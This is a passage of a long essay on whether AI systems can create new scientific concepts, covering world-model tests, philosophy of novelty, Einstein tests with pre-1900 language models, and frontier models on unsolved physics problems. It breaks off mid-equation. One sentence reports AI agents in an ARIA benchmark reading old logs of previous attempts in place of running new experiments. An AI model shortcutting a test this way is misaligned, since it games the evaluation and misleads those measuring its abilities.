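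Researchers trained a neural network to predict the positions of planets in many simulated solar systems, and its predictions were accurate even for systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples giving the force on a planet at points along its orbit. The network predicted forces poorly, although a network that already represented force, or something close to it, should have needed few examples. When the researchers searched for a formula that described the predicted forces, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and different samples of solar systems gave different laws.

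Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, which is easiest to follow in the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A network that represents the board should treat such sequences alike, even on a new task. The researchers gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the network on a few labelled sequences and looked at its answers for others. They repeated this with many sets of labels and calculated two scores:

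R = P(same answer, given the same board)

D = P(different answers, given different boards)

P stands for probability. Both scores are needed because a network that always answered 1 would have a perfect R but a D of zero.

The tested networks did not consistently distinguish boards in this way. They tended to group together boards that allowed the same next moves. This makes sense because they were trained to predict legal moves, and two boards with the same legal moves did not need different predictions. A network's concepts can change while its output space stays fixed, but a fixed output space can leave it with little reason to form some of them. AlphaZero also outputs moves, but it is trained to win, so it has to distinguish boards that allow the same moves but favour different players.

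Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit result depended on how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random list of numbers, so the network began training with no indication that neighbouring intervals were close together. Even after training, it had only a rough map of space. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover positions from the network, they got an R² of 0.86, where 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Newton's force depends on distance, so an inaccurate map makes it much harder to learn.

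Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, added random errors to the positions in training so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes, and varied how many past positions it could see. The last change had the most interesting effect. Newton's laws imply that two recent positions are enough to find the next:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

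Here r is position, a is acceleration and Δt is the time between observations. Suppose a planet circles the Sun at a distance of 1, in units that make its acceleration towards the Sun 1, with observations every 0.2 units of time. If it moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) between two observations, the first two terms continue its path in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration term subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives the correct position, (0.980, 0.199). A network given only two positions therefore has to calculate the acceleration or something equivalent.

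A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can instead fit an ellipse and follow it. Linear probes found this difference:

| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

This is good evidence that the earlier failure was not a general limit of transformers, but weaker evidence that a transformer can find Newton's concept without help. Liu and colleagues chose to show the network two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equations. Networks that saw more of the orbit made more accurate predictions, so optimising for prediction alone would have favoured Kepler's approach. Every orbit in the simulation also had the same Sun, so the network did not have to learn how force depends on mass.

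Vafa and colleagues had tested how a network behaved on new tasks because, they argued, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. The reply by Liu and colleagues relied on probes instead, and they acknowledge that probes require someone to know in advance what to look for.

### Whether existing concepts limit what a network can find

People used existing concepts to design all these experiments. Some philosophers conclude that a system designed in this way cannot change those concepts. Champion, in *Strong Novelty Regained*, reconstructs their reasoning as the Concept-free Design Argument:

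1. Strong novelty is a change in how scientists conceptualise phenomena.
2. If people use existing concepts of the phenomena to design a model, it will not produce or prompt a significant change of concepts.
3. Such design choices therefore limit strong novelty.

Champion draws this mainly from two philosophers, Emanuele Ratti and Florian Boge. In 2020 Ratti distinguished three grades of novelty in molecular biology and genomics. In the weakest, N1, a machine-learning result suggests a new model that fits into an existing family of models. In N2, the family needs revision, for example because it describes a mechanism incorrectly. In N3, the result changes the background theory that biologists use to conceptualise phenomena.

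Ratti thinks that machine learning achieves only N1. Many systems learn from examples that people have labelled in existing terms. Others group unlabelled examples, but biologists then interpret the groups in existing terms too. He accepts that N2 is possible in principle, but expects researchers to judge surprising outputs by current theory and so distrust any that would require revising it.

In a 2022 paper, Boge is concerned with understanding. A deep network can predict well without anyone giving a meaning to its parts, and it is hard to tell which features of the data the network uses. To learn about a mechanism from it, scientists need concepts for its inputs and outputs, and enough background knowledge to connect what it learned with the world. Boge allows that deep learning might prompt radical changes of concept, but he thinks that where there is little background theory, this would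 depend on having the "right set of geniuses" to make the connection. This is a weaker claim than the second premise, which denies that such a model could even prompt a significant change.

Champion answers that identifying a phenomenon is different from understanding it. A network that predicts where aftershocks will follow an earthquake needs data labelled with where past aftershocks occurred. The label "aftershock" contains no information about how the main earthquake is related to the later ones, which is what seismologists want to conceptualise. Labelling can also require very few assumptions. In particle physics, for example, researchers can label events only as "background" or "anomaly" and then examine the anomalies for new types of particle.

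This answer seems right for aftershocks, but labels do harm when they are based on the classification that needs to change, as labels based on the established fault types would have done before Wilson.

A similar distinction applies to inductive biases, which are design choices that make a network favour some solutions over others. Boge's worry about these biases draws on use novelty, the idea that a fact supports a theory more strongly if nobody used it to build the theory. If designers build in what they expect to find, finding it shows little. Champion replies that an assumption may be provisional, or may concern an aspect of the phenomenon that the theory need not explain. She also distinguishes background theory, which supplies a general framework, from local theory, which identifies or explains the phenomenon, and regards independence from local theory as a better sign of strong novelty.

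The physics experiments fit this distinction well. SciNet's built-in assumption of steady change was close to the astronomy it was supposed to find. Li, Gu and Wu assumed only that the variables follow a differential equation, so their finding of constant rates counts for more. By the same standard, Liu and colleagues deserve less credit for finding force, because restricting the network to two positions built in part of Newton's theory. Representing position with ordinary numbers required a much weaker assumption, since any theory of orbits would treat nearby points as close together.

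Another problem with the second premise is that it would exclude people too. A scientist can use an existing concept to obtain a result that later shows the concept to be inadequate, as Planck did with the concepts of classical physics.

### When a feature becomes a shared concept

A network can contain a useful feature long before scientists have a new concept. Schut and colleagues set a fairly low standard for what counts as a concept. The knowledge must transfer to another player and help with new problems. This excludes features that are useful in only one position, as well as the double pendulum's unidentified variables until someone shows that they help with a task the network wasn't trained on.

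People can learn a feature without naming it first. The grandmasters saw no labels for the concepts and had to infer them from examples. Kuhn thought scientists learn much of their framework in a similar way, by studying past achievements rather than definitions. Naming a concept can even hide what is new about it. Schut and colleagues point out that a description in ordinary words will inevitably resemble existing ideas, and that a really new concept may need a new term.

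In science, other researchers must usually be able to tell when a concept applies, measure it independently and disagree about it, which requires more than transferring it from a network to four players. Anyone with a thermometer and a balance can check a value for specific heat, but outside researchers can't check a vector in AlphaZero's activations because DeepMind has not released the network. Other players can study the idea through the puzzles, but each may infer something slightly different.

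Champion argues that Ratti and Boge often confuse automating science with advancing it, because they ask what a machine produces alone instead of what people and machines learn together. Whether the system or a person completed the concept matters for premise 3 but not for premise 4. A patient would gain just as much from a new disease category if a network found the pattern and a doctor named it.

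In chess, it is unusually easy to turn a network's feature into a shared concept, because players agree on what counts as winning and can test an unnamed idea by playing it. Scientists who find an unfamiliar variable in a network may not know which experiment would show what it is.

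## Language models tested on discoveries made after their training data

A language model can output any text, including a paper that introduces a new concept. Ordinary use can't show whether it would write such a paper without having been trained on one, because training data from the modern internet includes many descriptions of relativity, quanta and plate tectonics. Researchers have therefore proposed the Einstein test, which gives an AI system only the knowledge available before a known discovery and checks whether the system makes that discovery.

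### How the Einstein test works

In the fullest version of the test, a committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it. The developers share the system's design and training procedure so that the testers can check that no later knowledge gets in. The testers then describe the problem scientists faced at the time, without pointing to the facts that turned out to matter. If the system asks for an experiment, experts supply the result, as long as scientists of the period could have obtained it. The system passes if it produces a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. Several details are still undecided, including the time limit and how many discoveries a system would have to reproduce.

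Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a more specific version in February 2026. He would train a model on text up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. That date makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on everything published through 1911 would therefore start with one of the theory's central ideas, which a 1906 cutoff would exclude.

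Wolf suggested a version of the test that doesn't need old books, in which testers take a recent discovery that a model shouldn't know about yet and see whether the model starts asking the right questions.

### Hla's model of pre-1900 text

Michael Hla has come closest to running the test, in his 2026 project Machina Mirabilis. He trained a language model, GPT-1900, on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. The model has 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which is small by current standards. In his prompts, Hla listed the assumptions of classical physics and asked which failed. During further training, a modern language model scored the answers, and GPT-1900 learned to produce answers that scored well.

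Some of the model's answers sounded like twentieth-century physics. It wrote that light is made up of definite quantities of energy, and it suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla thought it was probably parroting plausible words, and he did not claim that it had discovered either idea.

Other tests support him. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested GPT-1900 on two sets of multiple-choice questions in school science before it was trained to follow instructions. It got 36.7 per cent right on the easier set and 23.9 per cent on the harder one, where guessing among four answers would give about 25. Qwen3-4B, a modern model of similar size, scored 77.4 and 51.6 per cent. The questions' modern wording probably accounts for some of the gap. On a different test, about everyday situations, GPT-1900 improved from 32 to 36 per cent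 when Luo and colleagues rewrote the questions in nineteenth-century prose. Still, a model that does no better than chance on the harder school-science questions is unlikely to have arrived at the idea of the quantum by reasoning.

The prompts also gave the models part of the answer. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled. As Djajadikerta recounts, many physicists, including Michelson, kept the ether and supposed that its effects were somehow hidden. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink by just enough to cancel the expected signal. He added an assumption, whereas Einstein dropped one. Nobody at the time had a list of assumptions that included the faulty one. Giving a model such a list and telling it that something on the list fails rules out Lorentz's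 approach in advance.

A list also makes lucky answers likely. Suppose a prompt lists five assumptions, one of which is the right one to reject. A model choosing at random would be right a fifth of the time, and its chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. To separate luck from insight, researchers would have to count the failures as well, or ask the model what follows from its answer. Einstein, for example, used the equivalence of gravity and acceleration to calculate how much starlight should bend.

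A modern model used as the judge was trained on the work of Einstein and Planck, so it may give higher marks to answers that sound like them, even if the reasoning is poor. Rewarding those answers over many rounds moves the old model towards modern physics, even though its training data contains no modern text.

### Talkie and TypewriterLM

Two other groups have trained larger models on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens dating from 1700 to 1913.

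Neither group reports testing its models on discovery. Levine and colleagues suggest testing Talkie on inventions and ideas that came after its cutoff, such as Turing's 1936 paper on computation. They also repeat Hassabis's question about general relativity, but Talkie's cutoff is far too late to test it on that or on most of quantum mechanics. Luo and colleagues mention the Einstein test only as a possible use for models like theirs.

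The closest thing to a discovery test is Talkie's attempt at programming, because its training text predates digital computers. Levine and colleagues showed models like Talkie a few example Python programs and asked them to write new ones. Every correct answer was either a simple one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, Talkie saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This may show some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, but it falls far short of inventing a new concept.

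Both groups had trouble keeping later text out of their training data. Talkie's training text included information about the founding of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. TypewriterLM correctly answered questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these two leaks to library records that list the year a journal began instead of the year of each volume, so later volumes of old journals passed the filter. This error is especially serious for an Einstein test because physicists published relativity and quantum theory mainly in journals that had begun long before.

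Measured leaks are rare, partly because the models recall so little. Luo and colleagues asked about 1,744 historical events. The version of TypewriterLM with the most training in answering questions gave a correct year and some further detail for 6.2 per cent of the events before its cutoff and for one of the 1,168 events after it (0.1 per cent). A model that recalled more of the same text might reveal many more leaks. An average over all of history is also the wrong measure for testing discovery, since a single misdated physics textbook in the training data could spoil the test.

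Using a modern model during training can also bring in later habits. Levine and colleagues used one to judge Talkie's answers, and after this stage a smaller version of Talkie wrote in the numbered lists popular on the internet. Luo and colleagues were stricter. They built TypewriterLM's example answers from old documents, and each answer could use only words from its source passage and a short list of words like "the".

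Old text is also scarce, and the software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the uncorrected text learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. More accurate modern software sometimes inserted modern facts.

The choice of text may matter even more than its quality. TypewriterLM's corpus is entirely English, with 97.7 per cent of it from books in Harvard's libraries and 0.13 per cent from Royal Society papers. Planck and Einstein published in German, so if TypewriterLM failed to find general relativity, the reason might be that its corpus lacked the physics Einstein started from. Hla has made some progress on the quantity of text. *GPT-1905*, which he published under the username mhla, describes a sister model of the same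 size as GPT-1900, trained on about 40 billion tokens with a cutoff just before special relativity.

For now, a model could pass the Einstein test because later text leaked into its training data, or fail because the collection of texts it learned from was poor. Larger collections would help with the second problem but would be harder to keep free of later text.

Some researchers avoid using old text. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate known discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms and give them to modern models. This makes the answers harder to recite, though a model may still recognise a familiar idea in plain words. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, instead asks AI agents to work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds. These rules are unpublished, but leaks still occurred. In early runs, agents that could see old logs sometimes looked through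 previous attempts instead of doing new experiments.

### Zahavy's argument

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that language models would fail even a perfectly clean test. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, takes general relativity as his example and uses three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction draws a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a cause or a new rule to explain something surprising. His argument runs roughly as follows:

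1. Einstein did not reach general relativity by induction, because Newton's theory had almost no prediction error to reduce.
2. He did not reach its axioms by deduction, because deduction starts from axioms.
3. He must therefore have reached them by abduction.
4. He did this by imagining physical experience, such as falling from a roof and no longer feeling gravity.
5. A language model has no physical experience to draw on, so it cannot take this step.

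Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given the physical assumptions Einstein had by 1915. It might even avoid a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Zahavy suggests that a machine could find such errors by trying different subsets of the assumptions. He lists seven requirements that Einstein wanted to meet, which have only 128 subsets. But the mistake was in an unstated belief about what unchanging gravitational fields look like, so someone would first have had to add that belief to the list.

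These concessions affect what passing Hassabis's test would show. If the equivalence of gravity and acceleration was in print by 1911, a model that passed would mostly have done what Zahavy already thinks models can do.

### A contradiction instead of a prediction error

Premise 1 is nearly true of general relativity. Experiments had shown that bodies fall at the same rate to within about one part in a billion, and the only known failure of Newton's theory was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system trained only to reduce prediction errors would have had very little error left to reduce.

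The premise does not apply well to other discoveries. Michelson and Morley's result contradicted a prediction, and Planck was led to his formula by the failed predictions of Wien's. Even for general relativity, prediction errors mattered once the search had begun. Zahavy notes that by the summer of 1915 Einstein knew his 1913 theory gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, and that this was one reason he lost confidence in it.

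Einstein also had a signal of a different kind, because Newton's law of gravity contradicts special relativity. The law is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where r is the distance between two bodies at a single instant. In special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same instant. If two events are simultaneous for one observer and a distance x apart, an observer moving at speed v along the line between them finds that they differ in time by

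Δt′ = (vx/c²)/√(1 − v²/c²)

The Sun and the Earth are about 150 million km apart. For an observer moving at 30 km a second, Δt′ is about 0.05 seconds, and in that time the Earth travels 1.5 km along its orbit. The two observers would therefore put slightly different positions into Newton's law, and the law doesn't specify which to use. The effect was too small for any astronomer to measure in 1907. But a physicist could find the conflict by calculation, and presumably so could a program that searched for contradictions between theories.

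Zahavy accepts most of this. He describes Einstein's motive as a clash between action at a distance and field theories, and he thinks an AI system could plausibly flag a conflict between Maxwell's equations and Newton's absolute time. But he replies that finding an error is different from knowing how to fix it, which is right and is the stronger part of his argument. A prediction error usually shows how far off a theory is, and in many training methods it also shows which way to adjust each of the model's parameters, whereas a contradiction shows only that something has to change. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed theories of gravity that agreed with special relativity and left space flat, so removing the contradiction did not by itself lead to Einstein's theory.

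But contradictions can still guide a search. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, by Michael Shalyt and colleagues, proposes that a system should try out temporary axioms, work out what follows and revise the axioms whenever it finds a contradiction. The contradictions would then act much like a training loss. Another of Einstein's clues, also not an error, was that gravitational and inertial mass are equal, which Newton's theory treats as a coincidence.

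### Whether the jump needs a body

Premises 4 and 5 are harder to test. Einstein reported that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, but such reports are weak evidence about how a discovery happened, and even weaker evidence about how it must happen. He imagined a man falling off a roof without having fallen off one himself, and what he imagined follows from the well-known fact that falling bodies accelerate at the same rate. If a falling man lets go of a stone, both accelerate at g, so the stone's acceleration relative to him is g − g = 0 and it stays beside him. A system that had only read about falling bodies could work this out.

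Einstein's bold assumption was that no experiment, including one with light, could show the falling man that he was in a gravitational field. This may well have come from physical intuition, but it can be stated in words that physicists already used. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that Zahavy accepts that language models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms, but not that they can invent one for which language has no template. The equivalence of gravity and acceleration had such a template, since "gravity", "acceleration" and "equivalent" were all ordinary terms. The concepts changed later, when Einstein stopped treating gravity as a force and treated it as the curvature of space and time.

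GPT-1900's answer about gravity and acceleration shows that a small model can at least produce the words, given a helpful prompt and a modern judge. That is not the same as having the idea, but it suggests that the hard part is recognising which of many possible sentences deserves years of work.

Zahavy's conclusion is also less sweeping than his title. He thinks systems able to act inside a realistic simulation, for example by cutting the cable of an imagined lift, could eventually make the jump. He limits his proposal to the physical sciences. He suggests that strong beliefs about how the world ought to be structured, such as Kepler's belief in the central place of the Sun, can also guide a discovery. A language model could presumably have such beliefs without a body.

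### Three categories of discovery

Shalyt and colleagues come closer to the view that choosing is the hard part. In their July 2026 paper, they sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories.

| Category | What is new | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution or capability | Transistors | Predicting protein shapes and weather |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
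| C | A principle or mathematical framework | Calculus, general relativity | None |

Category C overlaps only partly with ontology change. Copernicus reclassified the Earth without inventing any mathematics. Calculus gave physicists a new language, but it didn't change how they classified the things they already knew about.

Shalyt and colleagues think a large enough search easily produces new ideas, so they attribute the empty cell to the difficulty of judging which ideas are worth the effort rather than to a lack of creativity. The best physicists have a feeling for this but seldom write it down, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards what most experts would say, whereas Einstein held on to an unusual idea for years.

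The empty cell is weaker evidence than it looks, because people rarely make Category C discoveries either. Suppose physicists make one every ten years on average, at random times. Machines that made them at the same rate as the whole profession would have about an 82 per cent chance of making none in two years. The evidence will become stronger if models keep improving at Categories A and B for another decade and the cell stays empty.

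### Frontier models on unsolved problems

The largest models cannot take a historical Einstein test because their training data already includes the historical discoveries, but physicists can give them problems that nobody has solved or published. In early 2026 the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger took OpenAI a problem about the scattering of gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. He chose it because his group had failed to solve it but he could state it clearly. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and a more powerful internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the result and writing it up. This is a Category B discovery, and in Battleday and Gershman's terms people had already done the hard part by formulating the problem.

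For a larger trial in the autumn, Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bangalore, and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading researcher about a day. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 per correct answer. Raju's team first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the physicists' own solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The models had internet access, but *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) notes that removing it made little difference.

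No model can have memorised the answers to unpublished problems, so these results are much cleaner evidence than anything from GPT-1900. But the problems tested known methods, and each had an answer that the physicists could check. Astra failed only the least well-defined problem, which gave a curve and asked for the differential equation behind it but was ambiguous about what would count as an answer. One failure is too few to support a conclusion. Raju does not plan a second set, because the contributors had already sent the hardest problems they could.

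In mathematics, AI systems have produced results that surprised experts, but it is less clear that they have produced new concepts. Shalyt and colleagues cite two cases. An OpenAI model combined techniques from two existing fields to disprove a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a set of polynomial equations can be run backwards. The construction was opaque until later work explained and generalised it in geometric terms. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, discusses an October 2026 paper by the particle physicist Nathaniel Craig on a fifty-year-old problem in particle theory. Woit compares Astra's role to that of a mathematical collaborator who supplies long rigorous arguments, while Craig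 chose the strategy, which extends a method from 1998. In November, there were claims that AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* gives much of the credit for that month's results to Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but mathematicians have to judge whether it contains a new concept. The clearest cases so far look like new combinations of existing concepts.

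### The quantum gravity preprint

The most ambitious claim came on 25 November 2026, when *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* proposed a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists have sought for most of a century. Its only author, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at OpenAI and is affiliated with Stanford, worked on it with Astra for several months and used about 400 million tokens. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the physicist David Deutsch that a model which found a quantum theory of gravity and could explain its reasoning would count as having general intelligence. Deutsch agreed, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

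Standard attempts at a quantum theory of gravity start with a fixed background of space and time and treat gravity as small ripples on it, but the calculations give infinite answers at high energies. Chandrasekaran starts instead with two events, one after the other, and the region between the light spreading out from the earlier event and the light converging on the later one. He solves part of Einstein's equations on the region's boundary by classical methods, which leaves fewer independent variables, and then converts the relations among those variables into quantum form. He reports a finite value for a process in which a pair of gravitons, the quanta of gravity, appears and disappears. Expanding the same result in the usual way gives an infinity.

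He also recovers the known formula for the entropy of a black hole, S = A/4, where A is the area of its horizon in natural units. RBC-Ukraine's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* reports that one coefficient in his correction to the formula matches a value the physicist Ashoke Sen had derived by a different method.

Many experts were unimpressed. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* collects several reactions. Jonathan Oppenheim, of University College London, wrote that the paper does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. Xataka points out that he supports a rival theory. Woit dismissed the paper as worthless and a publicity stunt. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri gave more credit to the labour involved, which he thought would have taken years without AI.

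One of the more specific and useful criticisms concerns general relativity's requirement that the laws not depend on the choice of coordinates. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) summarises one critic's objection that Chandrasekaran takes this requirement as an axiom without showing that any consistent theory satisfies all his axioms. The preprint acknowledges that it covers only empty space, that one step is heuristic, and that it offers nothing anyone can currently measure.

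Even if the theory holds up, it would be poor evidence that a language model can change the concepts of physics. In an October talk about his other work with AI, Chandrasekaran said that the scientist's part is to choose the question, set the physical assumptions and judge which answers matter, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026). The central idea also has precedents in the preprint's references, which include papers on light-cone descriptions of gravity that Michael Reisenberger published from 2007 onwards and one that Chandrasekaran wrote with Éanna Flanagan in 2023.

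Leaked answers are a problem here too. Five days before the preprint appeared, the physicist Hontas Farmer argued on Science 2.0 that an AI-assisted theory's match with a known result means little if the result may have been in the model's training data. The entropy formula and Sen's coefficient were both in print long before Astra. Matching them is a necessary check on any theory of quantum gravity, but it cannot show what Astra would have found without them. A numerical prediction of something new, made public before anyone has the data, would convince Farmer, but the preprint does not contain one.

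## Whether changing concepts requires general intelligence

Premise 5 holds that changing concepts requires general intelligence. Altman and Deutsch relied on this premise when they agreed that solving quantum gravity would show general intelligence. Hassabis relies on it too. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying of a model that passes his version of the Einstein test, "If that is possible, that would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

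Mild changes to concepts don't require general intelligence, since BACON.4 introduced the concept of specific heat and could do almost nothing else. Ontology change might still require it.

### Three properties called "general"

Researchers don't agree on what "general" means. The Federal's *AI titans Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun clash over meaning of 'general intelligence'* reports that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks even people lack general intelligence, because evolution shaped their minds for particular challenges. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing "general" with "universal". He compares the brain to a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. That standard is too easy to meet to be useful here, because the two operations of combinatory logic also meet it and nobody would call them intelligent.

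For premise 5, it is more useful to separate three properties that the word "general" can refer to: breadth of subject, openness of vocabulary and freedom to choose the problem. A system can have any one of them without the others.

- **Breadth of subject:** A program that assigns library books to the classes of the Dewey Decimal system covers every subject people write about. It cannot add a class, and librarians decide what it works on.
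- **Openness of vocabulary:** AI-Newton defines its own terms, but only in mechanics, and people set its task.
- **Freedom to choose the problem:** Graffiti, a program from the 1980s, poses problems in graph theory, the study of points joined by lines. It does so by conjecturing inequalities between quantities on a list that people gave it. One conjecture was that the average distance between points in a connected graph never exceeds the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. The mathematician Fan Chung proved it in 1988.

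Changing concepts requires an open vocabulary by definition, so premise 5 would be trivial if "general" meant only having an open vocabulary. The interesting claim is that changing concepts also requires breadth. There are five main reasons to think so, and each can be tested on two imaginary cases: a system that works only in physics but can add and revise physical terms, and a narrow system working with people who name and interpret what it finds.

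### Analogies from distant fields

Scientists sometimes build a new concept by borrowing a structure from another field, which a system confined to one field seemingly couldn't do. Battleday and Gershman describe how James Clerk Maxwell arrived at the electromagnetic field by such borrowing. In 1855 he described Michael Faraday's lines of magnetic force using the mathematics of stresses in a continuous medium. From 1861 he looked for a mechanism, and pictured the medium as full of vortices. But vortices that spin the same way rub against each other, because their touching edges move in opposite directions. This reminded Maxwell of the idle wheels engineers put between gears, so he added small rolling particles between the vortices.

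The particles turned out to be a good model of electric current. If the touching edges of two vortices move in opposite directions at speeds v₁ and v₂, a particle rolling between them travels at

u = (v₁ − v₂)/2

If both speeds are 6, the particle spins in place, but if they are 6 and 4, it moves along at 1. The speed of a vortex represented the strength of the magnetic force. In the simplest case, with straight field lines, a current therefore flows where the strength changes from one line to the next. Physicists later discarded the vortices and wheels but kept the equations.

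Everything Maxwell borrowed here came from mechanics. A system that knew only physics could have the same material, so his case supports the need for broad knowledge of physics but not much more.

Charles Darwin's reading of Thomas Malthus is better evidence that breadth matters. Malthus, an economist, argued that human populations grow faster than their food supply unless something checks them. Darwin read him in September 1838 and realised that in the resulting struggle, favourable variations would tend to survive. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at the idea of natural selection independently, also credited Malthus. That both men drew on the same source outside biology is hard to dismiss as coincidence.

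The case also counts against one of King's reasons for thinking that science suits AI. He argues that a system working on a scientific problem mainly needs to understand the problem's direct context, and doesn't need comprehensive knowledge of vegetables, politics and everything else. Darwin used some knowledge of both vegetables and politics, and nobody could have told him in advance which outside facts would matter. In *On the Origin of Species*, for example, he reported raising 233 cabbage seedlings from different varieties growing near each other, of which only 78 were true to their kind.

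Still, Malthus's point can be made entirely within biology. If a species doubled in number every year, one pair would become more than two million animals in 20 years. Actual numbers stay roughly level, so most offspring must die before they breed. A system limited to biology could work this out from breeding rates and population counts. Darwin had also sketched species as the branches of a tree in 1837, the year before he read Malthus. Malthus helped him explain how species change, but the clearest ontology change in his work, classification by descent, did not depend on that explanation.

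Some links between separate bodies of work take very little intelligence to find. King describes how Don Swanson connected papers on fish oil and blood viscosity with papers on Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that restricts blood flow to the fingers. No publication had linked the oil to the syndrome before. A program can search for such links by matching terms. Maxwell's analogy was harder to find because gears and magnets share a pattern of relations rather than a term. But DreamCoder, working only from numerical examples, found the pattern that the laws of gravity and electric force share.

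### Choosing what a theory must explain

Battleday and Gershman describe two steps that come before the search for a theory. Domain specification is choosing the phenomena the theory must explain, and constraint specification is choosing the existing knowledge it must be consistent with. Maxwell went through both steps repeatedly. He set aside most of what people knew about electricity and started with Faraday's work on induction and lines of force. Once his model could account for magnetism, he extended it to currents, and later to static electricity and light. To extend it to currents, he had to relax a constraint so that the model's particles could travel through a conductor.

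The case for breadth is that such choices depend on what matters, and a specialist system may lack that information. Battleday and Gershman think that building an AI scientist means shaping its "tastes, style, and preferences", as a good adviser does for a graduate student. One of the considerations they include is usefulness, which depends on life outside the laboratory. A system trained only on chemistry couldn't predict that a cheap fertiliser would do more good than a new dye. King likewise thinks people are still better at picking questions that are important rather than merely tractable.

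But Maxwell's choices seem to have depended almost entirely on physics. A physics-only system could start with the phenomena its model fits, add neighbouring ones when the equations extend to them, and drop any that no model fits. Nobody has shown that this procedure would work well, but it doesn't require knowledge of other subjects. The system would also have to be free to choose the problem, and an open vocabulary alone would not provide that freedom. When usefulness matters, people can supply the goal, as AlphaFold's developers did in choosing to predict a protein's final shape.

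### Judging a theory before the evidence is in

Scientists often have to commit years to an idea before any experiment can support it. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller worked against prevailing expectations for years before they discovered superconductivity in copper oxides. Good judgement about which ideas deserve the effort might depend on wide experience. But language models already cover more subjects than any physicist, and Shalyt and colleagues, in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, still find them weak at this kind of judgement. Breadth is therefore not enough, and the models may need something other than more of it.

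Physicists can also judge many theories by standards internal to physics. One of the paper's examples is the theory of superconductivity that Vitaly Ginzburg and Lev Landau published in 1950. They introduced a new quantity, ψ, which is zero in a normal metal and not zero in a superconductor. They then wrote down the simplest energy formula that the symmetries of the problem allowed. For a uniform material without a magnetic field, it is

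f = a|ψ|² + (b/2)|ψ|⁴

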